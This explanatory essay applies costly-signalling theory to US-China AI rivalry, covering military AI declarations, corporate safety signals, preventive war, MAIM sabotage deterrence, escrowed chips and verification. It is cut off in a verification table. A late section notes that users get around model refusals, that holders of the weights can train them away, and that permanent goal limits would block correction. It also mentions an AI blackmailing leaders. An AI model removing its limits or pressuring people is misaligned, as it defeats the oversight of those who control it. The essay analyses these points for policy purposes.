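James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that would hurt them to break, for instance by announcing it to voters who would punish a retreat. They sink costs by spending resources up front that they cannot recover. Mobilising troops does some of both, since it costs money immediately and makes fighting more attractive later.

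Kai Quek added two more kinds of signaling cost in 2021. The sender pays installment costs later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. It pays reducible costs up front but can recover part of them by acting as it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready for war recovers some of the cost if war comes, because the shelters save lives.

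Patell and Guest sort the four kinds by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. The AI examples in the table come from *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large testing facilities |
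| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | No | Continued accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Research into models whose workings people can interpret |

A signal is informative if honest states are more likely to send it than dishonest ones, and making it expensive does not guarantee this. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 5 to an honest state, because the rival then stops arming against it. The same trust is worth 9 to a state that secretly plans to exploit it, because the exploitation brings another 4. If building a testing centre is enough to earn trust and costs 3, both kinds of state will build one and the rival will learn nothing. If it costs 7, only the dishonest state will build one. Because the dishonest state gains more from being trusted, any cost high enough to deter it would also deter the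 honest state.

Now suppose a state earns trust by making a public pledge, and loses 6 if it breaks that pledge. The honest state loses nothing. The cheat gets 5 by keeping the pledge but only 3 (9 − 6) by breaking it, so it keeps the pledge too. The rival is then safe without knowing which kind of state it faces. This works only if the penalty is larger than the 4 (9 − 5) that the cheat would otherwise gain by breaking the pledge.

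Sunk costs are better at making threats believable than at showing restraint. Spending 6 to fortify a disputed island is worthwhile for a state that values the island at 9, but not for a bluffer that values it at 5. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, so it has more reason to spend on signaling restraint. They are concerned with AI leads large enough to threaten a rival's survival, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever a state that plans to cheat would gain from being trusted.

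Some of the brief's examples are therefore better evidence that a state is careful than that it is peaceful. Testing facilities and interpretable models help any military that wants reliable weapons, including one that plans to attack. They should still reassure a rival that fears accidents. The brief also lists licensing rules for algorithms as a sunk cost, although companies would pay most of it and a later government could repeal the rules.

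A rival can see when installment costs stop, an advantage that the table does not show. If a government stops its monthly reports on the chips in its data centres, its rival learns that something has changed, but the rival would get no such warning from a testing centre that already exists.

### Case one: military AI

The first case study covers what major powers signal about military AI and autonomous weapons. By the time the brief came out, the United States had sent three main signals. In 2022 it promised, jointly with Britain and France, to "maintain human control and involvement" in critical actions related to nuclear weapons, as SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) records. In early 2023 it updated its directive on autonomous weapons and proposed a political declaration on military AI. The audience included allies and the Pentagon's own commanders as well as China and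 Russia.

These signals mostly tied American hands, because allies and newspapers could point to the text if the United States fielded a weapon without the promised review. Testing and senior review also take staff time every year, which is a modest installment cost. But Washington did not give up any weapon it had openly planned to build. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called the declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers.

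Foreign readers could easily misunderstand the directive. Many people take its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean that a person approves every shot, so if an American drone chose its own target, they would think the United States had broken a promise. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the directive also does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. A rival might consider such software the greater danger, and Washington could expand its use without breaking its word.

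China's signals have been at least as ambiguous. In April 2018 it said at UN talks in Geneva that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. At about the same time, its air force announced a competition for swarms of autonomous drones. The two are compatible, but an American official who already distrusted Beijing would probably dismiss the proposed ban as propaganda and take the competition as evidence of China's real intentions.

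The American message has since become more aggressive. A Carnegie Endowment paper on autonomous drones quotes the White House's wish to "aggressively adopt" AI across the armed forces, and examines the many barriers that will slow this down. Because procurement delays take months of study to understand, Chinese analysts who see the slogan may well overestimate how fast American forces are changing.

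### Case two: "democratic AI"

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner use "democratic AI" to mean AI whose design and use protect human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The sender is again the US government, and its audiences are European allies, countries deciding whose technology to buy, American citizens and China.

Many of the statements require states to give up almost nothing. In 2018 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, promised to encourage industry to address safety, bias and misuse, according to Lawfare, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking that promise. The United States gave up more with President Biden's March 2023 order on commercial spyware, which barred federal agencies from using products that endangered national security or that foreign governments had used against dissidents.

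A statement of values can also do its sender unintended harm. The brief warns that it can cause a breach with partners who do not share the values and lead to charges of hypocrisy. An official in Paris may hear a speech about democratic AI as a promise that American products will respect privacy, while an official in Abu Dhabi may hear it as a warning that the Emirates will be the next country to lose access to chips. Washington later approved large chip sales to Gulf monarchies and brought them into Pax Silica, which gave the Emirati official reason to feel relieved but the French official reason to feel misled.

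These signals are especially unsuited to reassuring China. They may strengthen a coalition, but they show the Communist Party that Washington objects to its political system, which no agreement about AI could change. A government that wants both to organise democracies and to calm Beijing would do better to talk to Beijing about narrower subjects, such as accidents or nuclear weapons.

### Case three: OpenAI and Anthropic

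The third case study is about companies, because they build the most capable models and foreign governments often treat their behaviour as a sign of what the state intends. It compares how two American companies tried to show competitors, regulators and the public that they took safety seriously.

OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, describing dangerous behaviour that testers had found and what the company had done about it. The months of testing and the embarrassment of listing its own product's faults were mainly sunk costs for OpenAI. But the brief concludes that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 overshadowed this signal. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and its success led competitors to hurry their own products through safety reviews. OpenAI had not meant ChatGPT as a statement about safety, but competitors reacted to it much more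 than to the system card.

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat this as a costly signal of restraint because Anthropic lost revenue, and they class it as an installment cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

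It is hard to call the delay a signal, because few outsiders could have known about it for most of the time it lasted. Anthropic explained it publicly only in March 2023, the month it released Claude. The delay could not have reassured a competitor that had never heard of it, and one that had heard of the unreleased model might have hurried to catch up. In hindsight, the episode is better evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions.

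The comparison soon became part of a dispute at OpenAI, because Toner sat on the company's board. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Columbia Journalism Review writes that Altman thought the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic, and that he allegedly tried to remove her from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, citing The New Yorker, adds that he reportedly set board members against one another to do it.

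The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The paper was only one of several causes of the dismissal. In an interview summarised in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that its members learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. A law firm's review in 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety.

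Anthropic's later conduct shows how much its restraint depends on what other companies do. In February 2026 it changed its safety policy so that it could release models it had classified as dangerous if competitors had already released comparably risky ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A spokeswoman said that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In 2022 Anthropic had likewise held Claude back only until a similar product was on the market. A government should therefore expect the company to avoid releasing a dangerous model first, but to follow soon after a competitor does.

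Two months later, Anthropic did go first in showing restraint. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but gave access only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors a different reason, that Anthropic lacked the computing power for such a model. If that were true, Anthropic would have lost little by withholding the model, and the decision would be weak evidence of its caution. Outsiders could not settle the matter without knowing how much spare compute Anthropic had. Similarly, a state has to know roughly how much a rival gave up before it can learn anything from the sacrifice.

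### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Rivals may also overlook a signal that clearly required a sacrifice from the sender. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what evidence governments used to judge an adversary. The three cases were Jimmy Carter's and Ronald Reagan's judgements of the Soviet Union and Neville Chamberlain's of Nazi Germany.

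Theories of costly signalling predict that everyone will pay attention to actions that require a sacrifice, such as signing an arms treaty or cutting an army. But Yarhi-Milo found that leaders gave great weight to vivid information, above all their own impressions from meeting the other side. Their intelligence services relied on counts of weapons and troops, partly because they had spent years learning to count them.

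Personal impressions of another leader can mislead. In a famous case, Neville Chamberlain wrote after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that he had seen "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan's opinion of Soviet intentions also improved as he got to know Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he met five times, but Gorbachev backed up the impression with large concessions that required real sacrifices. A leader who has just had a good meeting cannot easily tell whether the impression it left is accurate.

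Officials who already consider an adversary hostile tend to explain away even an expensive gesture, for instance as a trick or a way to save money, while less suspicious officials are more likely to accept it. The same Chinese offer to limit a military AI system could therefore strengthen the opinions of both hawks and doves in Washington.

The study examines how observers reached their judgements, not whether they were right. All three cases involve Western democracies assessing dictatorships, because the dictatorships' archives are not good enough to study the reverse. Xi and his intelligence services may weigh evidence differently.

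If the pattern holds for AI, the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 may have influenced their beliefs about each other more than any testing laboratory could. Their intelligence services will count chips and data centres, which show how much a country could do but reveal very little about what it plans. A government that wants to persuade both the other side's leader and its intelligence services needs a different approach for each. It could, for example, send a trusted envoy to explain a new limit to the leader in person and give the analysts a monthly record of chip use.

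### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most theory about costly signals comes from research on threats, where a state wants to look determined. A state that promises restraint wants to look harmless, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds three reasons why that is harder.

Growing power makes a state's threats more believable, because a state that threatens to fight now will be even more willing to fight once it is stronger. It also makes promises of restraint less believable, because a weak state with hostile plans would also behave well while it waited. American observers had this problem with China in the early 2000s. China cooperated with many international rules, but they knew that it needed to avoid opposition while its economy grew. With AI, each side can see the other as the rising power. Beijing worries about what the next American models will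 do, and Washington worries about what China will do once it has enough chips.

An honest state also gives up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A leader who intends to defend an island loses nothing by promising to do so in very strong terms, but one who gives up a useful weapon to calm one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. If the United States slowed its work on military AI to reassure China, it would also have less protection against Russia, and China would face the same problem with India. Peaceful states therefore tend to make small gestures, which hostile states can copy without much risk. States could avoid this problem by building only defensive weapons if those weapons were effective and easy to recognise, but outsiders usually cannot tell defensive AI from offensive AI.

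Yoder's third reason is that the receiver often cannot tell the motive behind a friendly act. When Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing could have concluded that Washington no longer wanted to hold back Chinese AI. But Trump's stated reasons were commercial, so the decision mostly showed that he wanted the money. China's free AI models are also ambiguous, since a government would support them whether it wanted to help poorer countries or win their markets. In a dispute over territory, by contrast, a state has good reason to be honest about which issue it cares about most, because it wants concessions on that issue.

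The strongest tool for making threats believable is the audience cost, the punishment a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. Researchers measure it with survey experiments that describe an invented crisis to two groups. The first group is told that the president made a promise and broke it, and the second that the president did the same thing without having promised anything. If 50% of the second group approve of the president and only 40% of the first, the audience cost is ten percentage points.

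The results for promises of restraint are mixed. Yoder cites some experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, and others in which they did not appear. One likely reason is that voters tend to dislike concessions to a rival, so they forgive a leader who takes one back. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They also cite Cebul and colleagues (2021), who found that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable.

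Relying on voters to enforce a promise about AI would be unwise. Survey respondents know for certain that the president broke a promise, but real voters might never hear that the military had removed a human check on one of its AI models. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so any punishment would have to come from other officials or from abroad.

Foreign allies could also punish a state for breaking a promise, but Yoder expects this only if they matter to that state, could leave without serious harm to themselves and disapprove of what it did. Most American allies need American chips and protection, so their threat to leave is weak. The Netherlands has more influence than most because of ASML's machines, but its government might not object if Washington became tougher on a common rival.

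### What would Washington lose by hiding an AI incident?

The September 2026 pledge to open an incident channel is a useful test because both governments put it in writing. Suppose an American model causes a serious failure in China and Washington says nothing. Washington would lose little at home, where many voters and members of Congress might be angrier about a warning that revealed an American weakness to China than about the silence. It would lose more abroad if Beijing found out, because Beijing would probably stop sending its own warnings and be more likely to treat the next accident as an attack.

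Let *p* be the probability that Beijing discovers the failure anyway, *L* what Washington would then lose, and *D* the cost of disclosure in embarrassment and lost secrets. Washington does better by reporting if

*p* × *L* > *D*.

If *L* is 5 and *D* is 2, Washington should report once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. If it valued Chinese warnings more, so that *L* was 10, the threshold would fall to 20%.

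The pledge is most believable for incidents that could start a crisis. A failure that looks like an attack has, by definition, come to China's attention, so *p* is high. The pledge is much less believable for near misses that only an American company noticed, although those could teach both sides a lot.

Until the two governments define an incident, Washington could also stay silent without clearly breaking its word. A shared definition would tie its hands more tightly at almost no expense. The channel also needs a permanent duty office, which would be an installment cost, and secure equipment, which would be a reducible cost because a government recovers the expense only by using it. It needs reporting rules for companies too, which would make it riskier for officials to hide a failure because company staff and congressional investigators would know about it.

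Washington could also report something that Beijing had almost no chance of discovering (*p* near zero). A government that cared only about avoiding blame would keep quiet, so an early and slightly embarrassing report would suggest that Washington cared about more than that. It would not be proof, because a dishonest government might reveal small failures in order to hide a large one later, but it would have to keep accepting such embarrassments until it had a large failure to hide.

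### Secrecy, mixed audiences and changes of government

The best evidence about a model is often a test result that would also help a rival or a criminal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* responds that governments can choose whether to reveal an ability, how to reveal it and through which channel. A good precedent comes from December 1962, when a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to some of its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. He did not have to reveal any codes. A government could similarly publish which dangerous abilities it tests for and who can stop a release, while keeping the results secret. This is only a partial answer, because openness about one model does not show that there is no second, secret one.

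Even a public signal can cause trouble when it reaches audiences it wasn't meant for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, workers, governments and universities as parts of one system, in which calls for transparency and visible company products both act as signals. Hegseth was probably addressing slow Pentagon officials when he put speed ahead of alignment in his strategy, but the Chinese military can read it too. Leaders can avoid this by speaking privately, although private promises are easier to break. CSET suggests including signals in tabletop exercises with competitors as well as allies, in which officials act out a crisis. This is a sensible and inexpensive way for a government to learn how others misread it before a real crisis.

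A state and its companies may also send opposite messages. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal operations. Anthropic's refusal could do little to reassure China, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier and has contracts with several. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after changing its mind several times. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this volatility undercuts safety and governance worldwide. CSET expects matching statements from government and industry to be more convincing. That seems right, but a government cannot arrange them unless it is willing to force companies to agree, so it can keep promises about its own armed forces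 more easily than promises about an industry.

Changes of government are the most serious reason to doubt American promises about AI. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons with Xi two months before leaving office, and a casebook by Social Cyber refers to the "orphaning" of that understanding. Xi has led China since 2012 and his promises do not expire at an election, but no court or opposition party can hold him to them.

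American promises last longer when they become part of a law or an established procedure. The directive on autonomous weapons has survived three changes of president. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that human action is required to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot repeal that text alone, so Chinese analysts can reasonably trust it more than a summit statement. However, it is a statement of policy that carries no penalty, and they could not inspect the system it describes.

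## Could promises survive if one side expected a decisive lead?

A government can trust a rival's promise more easily if it could punish the rival for breaking it. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could secure its preferred outcomes indefinitely, would remove that protection. Some researchers expect the first state to build superintelligence to have such an advantage. A government that expected its rival to build it first would have to choose between relying on the rival's promises and attacking while it still could.

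### Why a state might attack first

A preventive attack uses force, or something close to it such as a cyberattack, to weaken a rival before an expected conflict. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses the danger in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The targets could include AI laboratories, chip factories, data centres and their power supplies, as well as the models and the people who build them. The attacker might use missiles, or sabotage so subtle that engineers blame a faulty component.

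The usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that if both assumptions are true, the state losing the race has a strong reason to start a war before the race ends. This motive is an extreme form of the commitment problem, since nobody could hold the leader to its promises once it had won.

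Leaders could also attack because they are mistaken about AI's capabilities. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders think it can do, so he advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential. Washington has limited control over such claims because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous change.

### Could AI make a nuclear power defenceless?

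To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, whose theory of war explains the commitment problem, doubts that AI could make this possible. The leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence against those that survived.

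A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and destroy them at about the same time. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. As a rough illustration, suppose the attacker must destroy 200 launchers and AI gives it a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it would destroy all 200 only about 13% of the time. A strike that destroyed 95% of the roughly 600 warheads China had in early 2025 would leave 30. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers more exotic methods, such as tiny drones that block launch mechanisms, and expects that potentially dozens of warheads would still work.

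The defender also has cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose launch plans by tossing a coin. No computer will have the information needed to predict the toss. If missile defences became very good, a state could deliver bombs by other routes. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

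Faster economic growth would not give the leader a decisive advantage either. Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with that of the United States but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. A state with weaker conventional forces can respond to a threat to its survival by raising the risk of nuclear war, and that risk may matter more than how many tanks each side has.

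This is a strong argument against a disarming strike, but a smaller lead could still be worth fighting over. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that feared for its nuclear weapons might also protect them in dangerous ways, for instance by programming missiles to need no contact after launch. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he considers that fanciful.

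In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND predicted that superintelligence would arrive unevenly and through "a thousand incremental steps". An AI might become brilliant at finding software flaws while remaining much less useful for designing submarines, and a new weapon would still take years to build. No single moment would then give one side complete dominance or the other an obvious reason to attack. However, small steps can come quickly, and Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden leap might act on that belief.

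### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, arguing that fear of an attack could itself restrain both sides. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

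Under MAIM, each state watches the other's AI projects. If one bids for dominance, the other sabotages it, perhaps with a covert cyberattack on a training run, then with missile strikes if that fails. Each should therefore expect its own bid to fail. The plan also includes steps to keep the threats under control, such as better communication and data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

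Critics object that nobody would know when to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But the training run that produces superintelligence may look much like the one before it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not yet meet standard conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat.

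Intelligence services would also struggle to follow a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are only rough guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Development is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

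False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if an intelligence service detected most real breakthroughs. Suppose that in any given month there is a 1% chance that a rival is about to achieve a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that the service detects 90% of real cases but raises the alarm in 5% of ordinary months. Over 10,000 months, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 85% of the time.

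Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to strike first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but expects it to slow AI development, not halt it permanently. It also warns that better security could make the arrangement more dangerous, because if laboratories became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left.

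Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter the state that is behind from attacking the leader's AI projects. Suppose the leader has projects worth 100 to it and its rival has projects worth 40. If each destroys half of the other's projects, the leader's advantage shrinks from 60 to 30. Mueller compares the rival's trade to giving up a rook to take a queen. To deter the rival, the leader would have to threaten something beyond AI, which increases the risk of a wider war.

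In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and governments should try to make them less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who show only that MAIM would be unstable, but it does not show that governments should adopt MAIM as a doctrine, particularly if they could reduce the fear that leads to sabotage.

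### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also at RAND, examine three scenarios and judge a preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. They find war relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The greater danger may therefore come from the leader, which might attack to keep others from catching up.

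The history of nuclear weapons mostly suggests that major powers don't attack each other to preserve a lead. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and raised the idea with Moscow, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can.

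China may also have little interest in stopping American research. Mueller suggests Beijing might prefer to let American companies go first, steal or copy what they learn, and then put the technology to better use. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller worries more about limited or hidden attacks, which look cheaper and are harder to trace but could still escalate.

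Two other chapters in the same volume disagree about whether speed increases the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the main risk comes from a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because it encourages everyone to cut corners. Openness would probably help in either case, but competitors in a hurry have strong reasons to avoid it.

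Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks on AI projects pointless than threaten to carry them out. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. These measures are useful whichever country leads, but they cost money, and companies may resist any that make their data centres less efficient. They also do little to reassure a rival that fears what the leader will do later.

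### Demonstrating restraint

In a February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could calm that fear in the hardest case, when it is about to gain a decisive advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to. They recommend that the United States consider restraint because a war would hurt it even if it won.

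They identify two main obstacles. In the power shift problem, AI makes the leader so strong that today's penalties no longer matter to it. A fine of $1 trillion would be a disaster for most governments, but not for one whose economy had grown a hundredfold. In the type shift problem, the leader becomes more aggressive, for instance after an election. Both problems are reasons to prefer costly signals in which the sender's loss depends on its later conduct, because only those can influence its choice once it has pulled ahead.

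### A worked illustration

The numbers below are invented, but the structure comes from the paper's appendices. A stronger state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a weaker state can attack now or wait. If it waits, the stronger state either holds back or dominates it. The weaker state does not know whether it faces a restrained leader, who gains nothing from domination, or an aggressive one.

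| Outcome | Weaker state | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| No war, leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No war, leader dominates | −100 | 0 | +40 |

If the leader will hold back with probability *q*, the weaker state loses 100 × (1 − *q*) on average by waiting and 30 by going to war. It waits only if *q* is at least 0.7, so a 60% chance of restraint is not enough to prevent a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

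A leader cannot prove its good intentions by spending money it cannot recover, because an aggressive leader would be willing to spend more than a restrained one. Suppose war would cost either kind of leader 30. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 70, because peace would also let it gain 40 through domination. At a price of 20 both would pay, and at 50 only the aggressive one would.

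If the penalty for domination is larger than 40, even an aggressive leader does better by holding back, so the weaker state can wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. But somebody must still be able to impose the penalty after the leader has gained its advantage. The penalty must also grow with the gain from domination. If AI growth raises that gain to 400, a penalty of 50 is no longer enough to deter an aggressive leader.

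An aggressive leader may also fear that its rival will catch up if it holds back. If it expects to lose 35 that way, a penalty of 50 would fail, because domination gives it −10 (40 − 50) and holding back gives it −35. At a penalty of 80, domination gives it −40. Both options are then worse than an immediate war at −30, so it would refuse the commitment and accept war. A restrained leader would still accept the commitment, so the weaker state could tell the two apart, but only by fighting the aggressive one.

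Type shift can undo trust that a leader has earned. Suppose the weaker state is 90% sure that the current leader is restrained, but sees a 25% chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. The probability of restraint then falls to 67.5% (0.9 × 0.75), which is just below the threshold, so the weaker state attacks.

Patell and Guest write that type shift can also break the penalty-based arrangement. Their conclusion assumes that the new leader values domination at more than the penalty. If the penalty is 50 and remains enforceable, a leader who turns aggressive and values domination at 40 will still hold back. A reliable penalty therefore protects better against changes of government than a reputation for good character does.

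Doubt that a decisive advantage is possible also makes peace easier to keep. If the weaker state thinks the leader has only a 50% chance of gaining one, it waits as long as it thinks restraint is at least 40% likely. If that chance is 30% or less, it waits even if it is certain the leader is aggressive. A more destructive war has a similar effect. If the weaker state's losses from war were 90 instead of 30, it would wait unless it thought restraint was less than 10% likely. The original numbers are therefore rather pessimistic for two nuclear powers, which helps explain why RAND researchers think preventive war is unlikely.

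### Assets held in escrow

One way to create a penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Money is a poor choice because the leader could wait to get it back and then attack, or become too rich to care about losing it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

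A very powerful state might retake the chips from their host by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so that state would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. But any host willing to destroy the chips would need protection from American pressure long before a crisis. Many American chips are already in foreign data centres, whose hosts have agreed to protect them and not to hold them hostage.

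The penalty could also be automatic. For example, a switch could cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. But a rival might try to trigger the switch with false evidence, and the United States might build other data centres without one.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. It let a participant restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China called the move invalid. Even an automatic penalty can therefore be disputed on whether it was triggered properly. This penalty also fell on a fairly weak state, and nobody has shown that such a mechanism would work against a dominant one.

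### Limits built into AI systems

A government could also try to make it technically impossible to dominate other countries, an approach Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The simplest version would be to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. An American model would then refuse to help attack a rival's independence, even if an American general asked it to.

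This would be a useful statement of intent but a weak guarantee. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the model's weights can train the refusals away cheaply. A model that obeyed its limits might still help build a successor without them, or invent a material that engineers later used in a weapon. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it would probably object even more to a model that protected China from American commanders.

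Developers could try to make the limits permanent, but that would be dangerous if the limits contained a mistake. People may need to correct a powerful AI system that behaves badly, and a design that prevents its owner from changing its goals would also prevent such corrections.

"Active shields" would instead build the limits into weapons, which would fire only after the other side had attacked and so couldn't be used for a first strike. The owner would have an incentive to feed such a weapon false evidence of an attack, and the rival would have an incentive to hide a real one. A missile that switches itself off over certain territory may be more practical, because it is easier to work out where a missile is than who started a war. In either case, the rival would need to know that the owner had no large stock of ordinary weapons, and the United States and China both have large stocks.

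### Institutional checks

Laws can make it harder for one reckless leader to order an attempt at domination. Under American law, the president must normally tell Congress's intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight senior members of Congress, and a president who gives no advance notice must report the action "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline.

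It could also require consultation before any first strike, though the wording would need care. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. Patell and Guest note that an attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers in combat and end within an afternoon. Congress did not pass that bill or two later attempts to reform war powers, and the Trump administration argued that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

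These checks help more with type shift than with power shift, because no legal check can make an attack less profitable. If an attack needs the consent of three independent bodies, and each has a 25% chance of turning aggressive, all three would do so only about 1.6% of the time. In practice the protection is smaller, because one party can control the White House and both chambers of Congress.

Announcing such checks could also alarm a rival. If Washington suddenly set rules for AI weapons capable of a disarming strike, Beijing might conclude that the United States was close to building them. Washington might draw the same conclusion about China if Beijing set such rules. It would be safer to adopt general rules on first strikes before anyone has reason to suspect a breakthrough.

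### What inspectors could check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. If the United States promised not to build AI capable of overpowering its rivals, China would need to know that known models stayed within the limits and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest consider both hard to verify, and say the technology for checking known models is still at a fairly early stage.

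| What to check | Method | State of the method in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, records of power use | In use | Does not show what the chips are doing |
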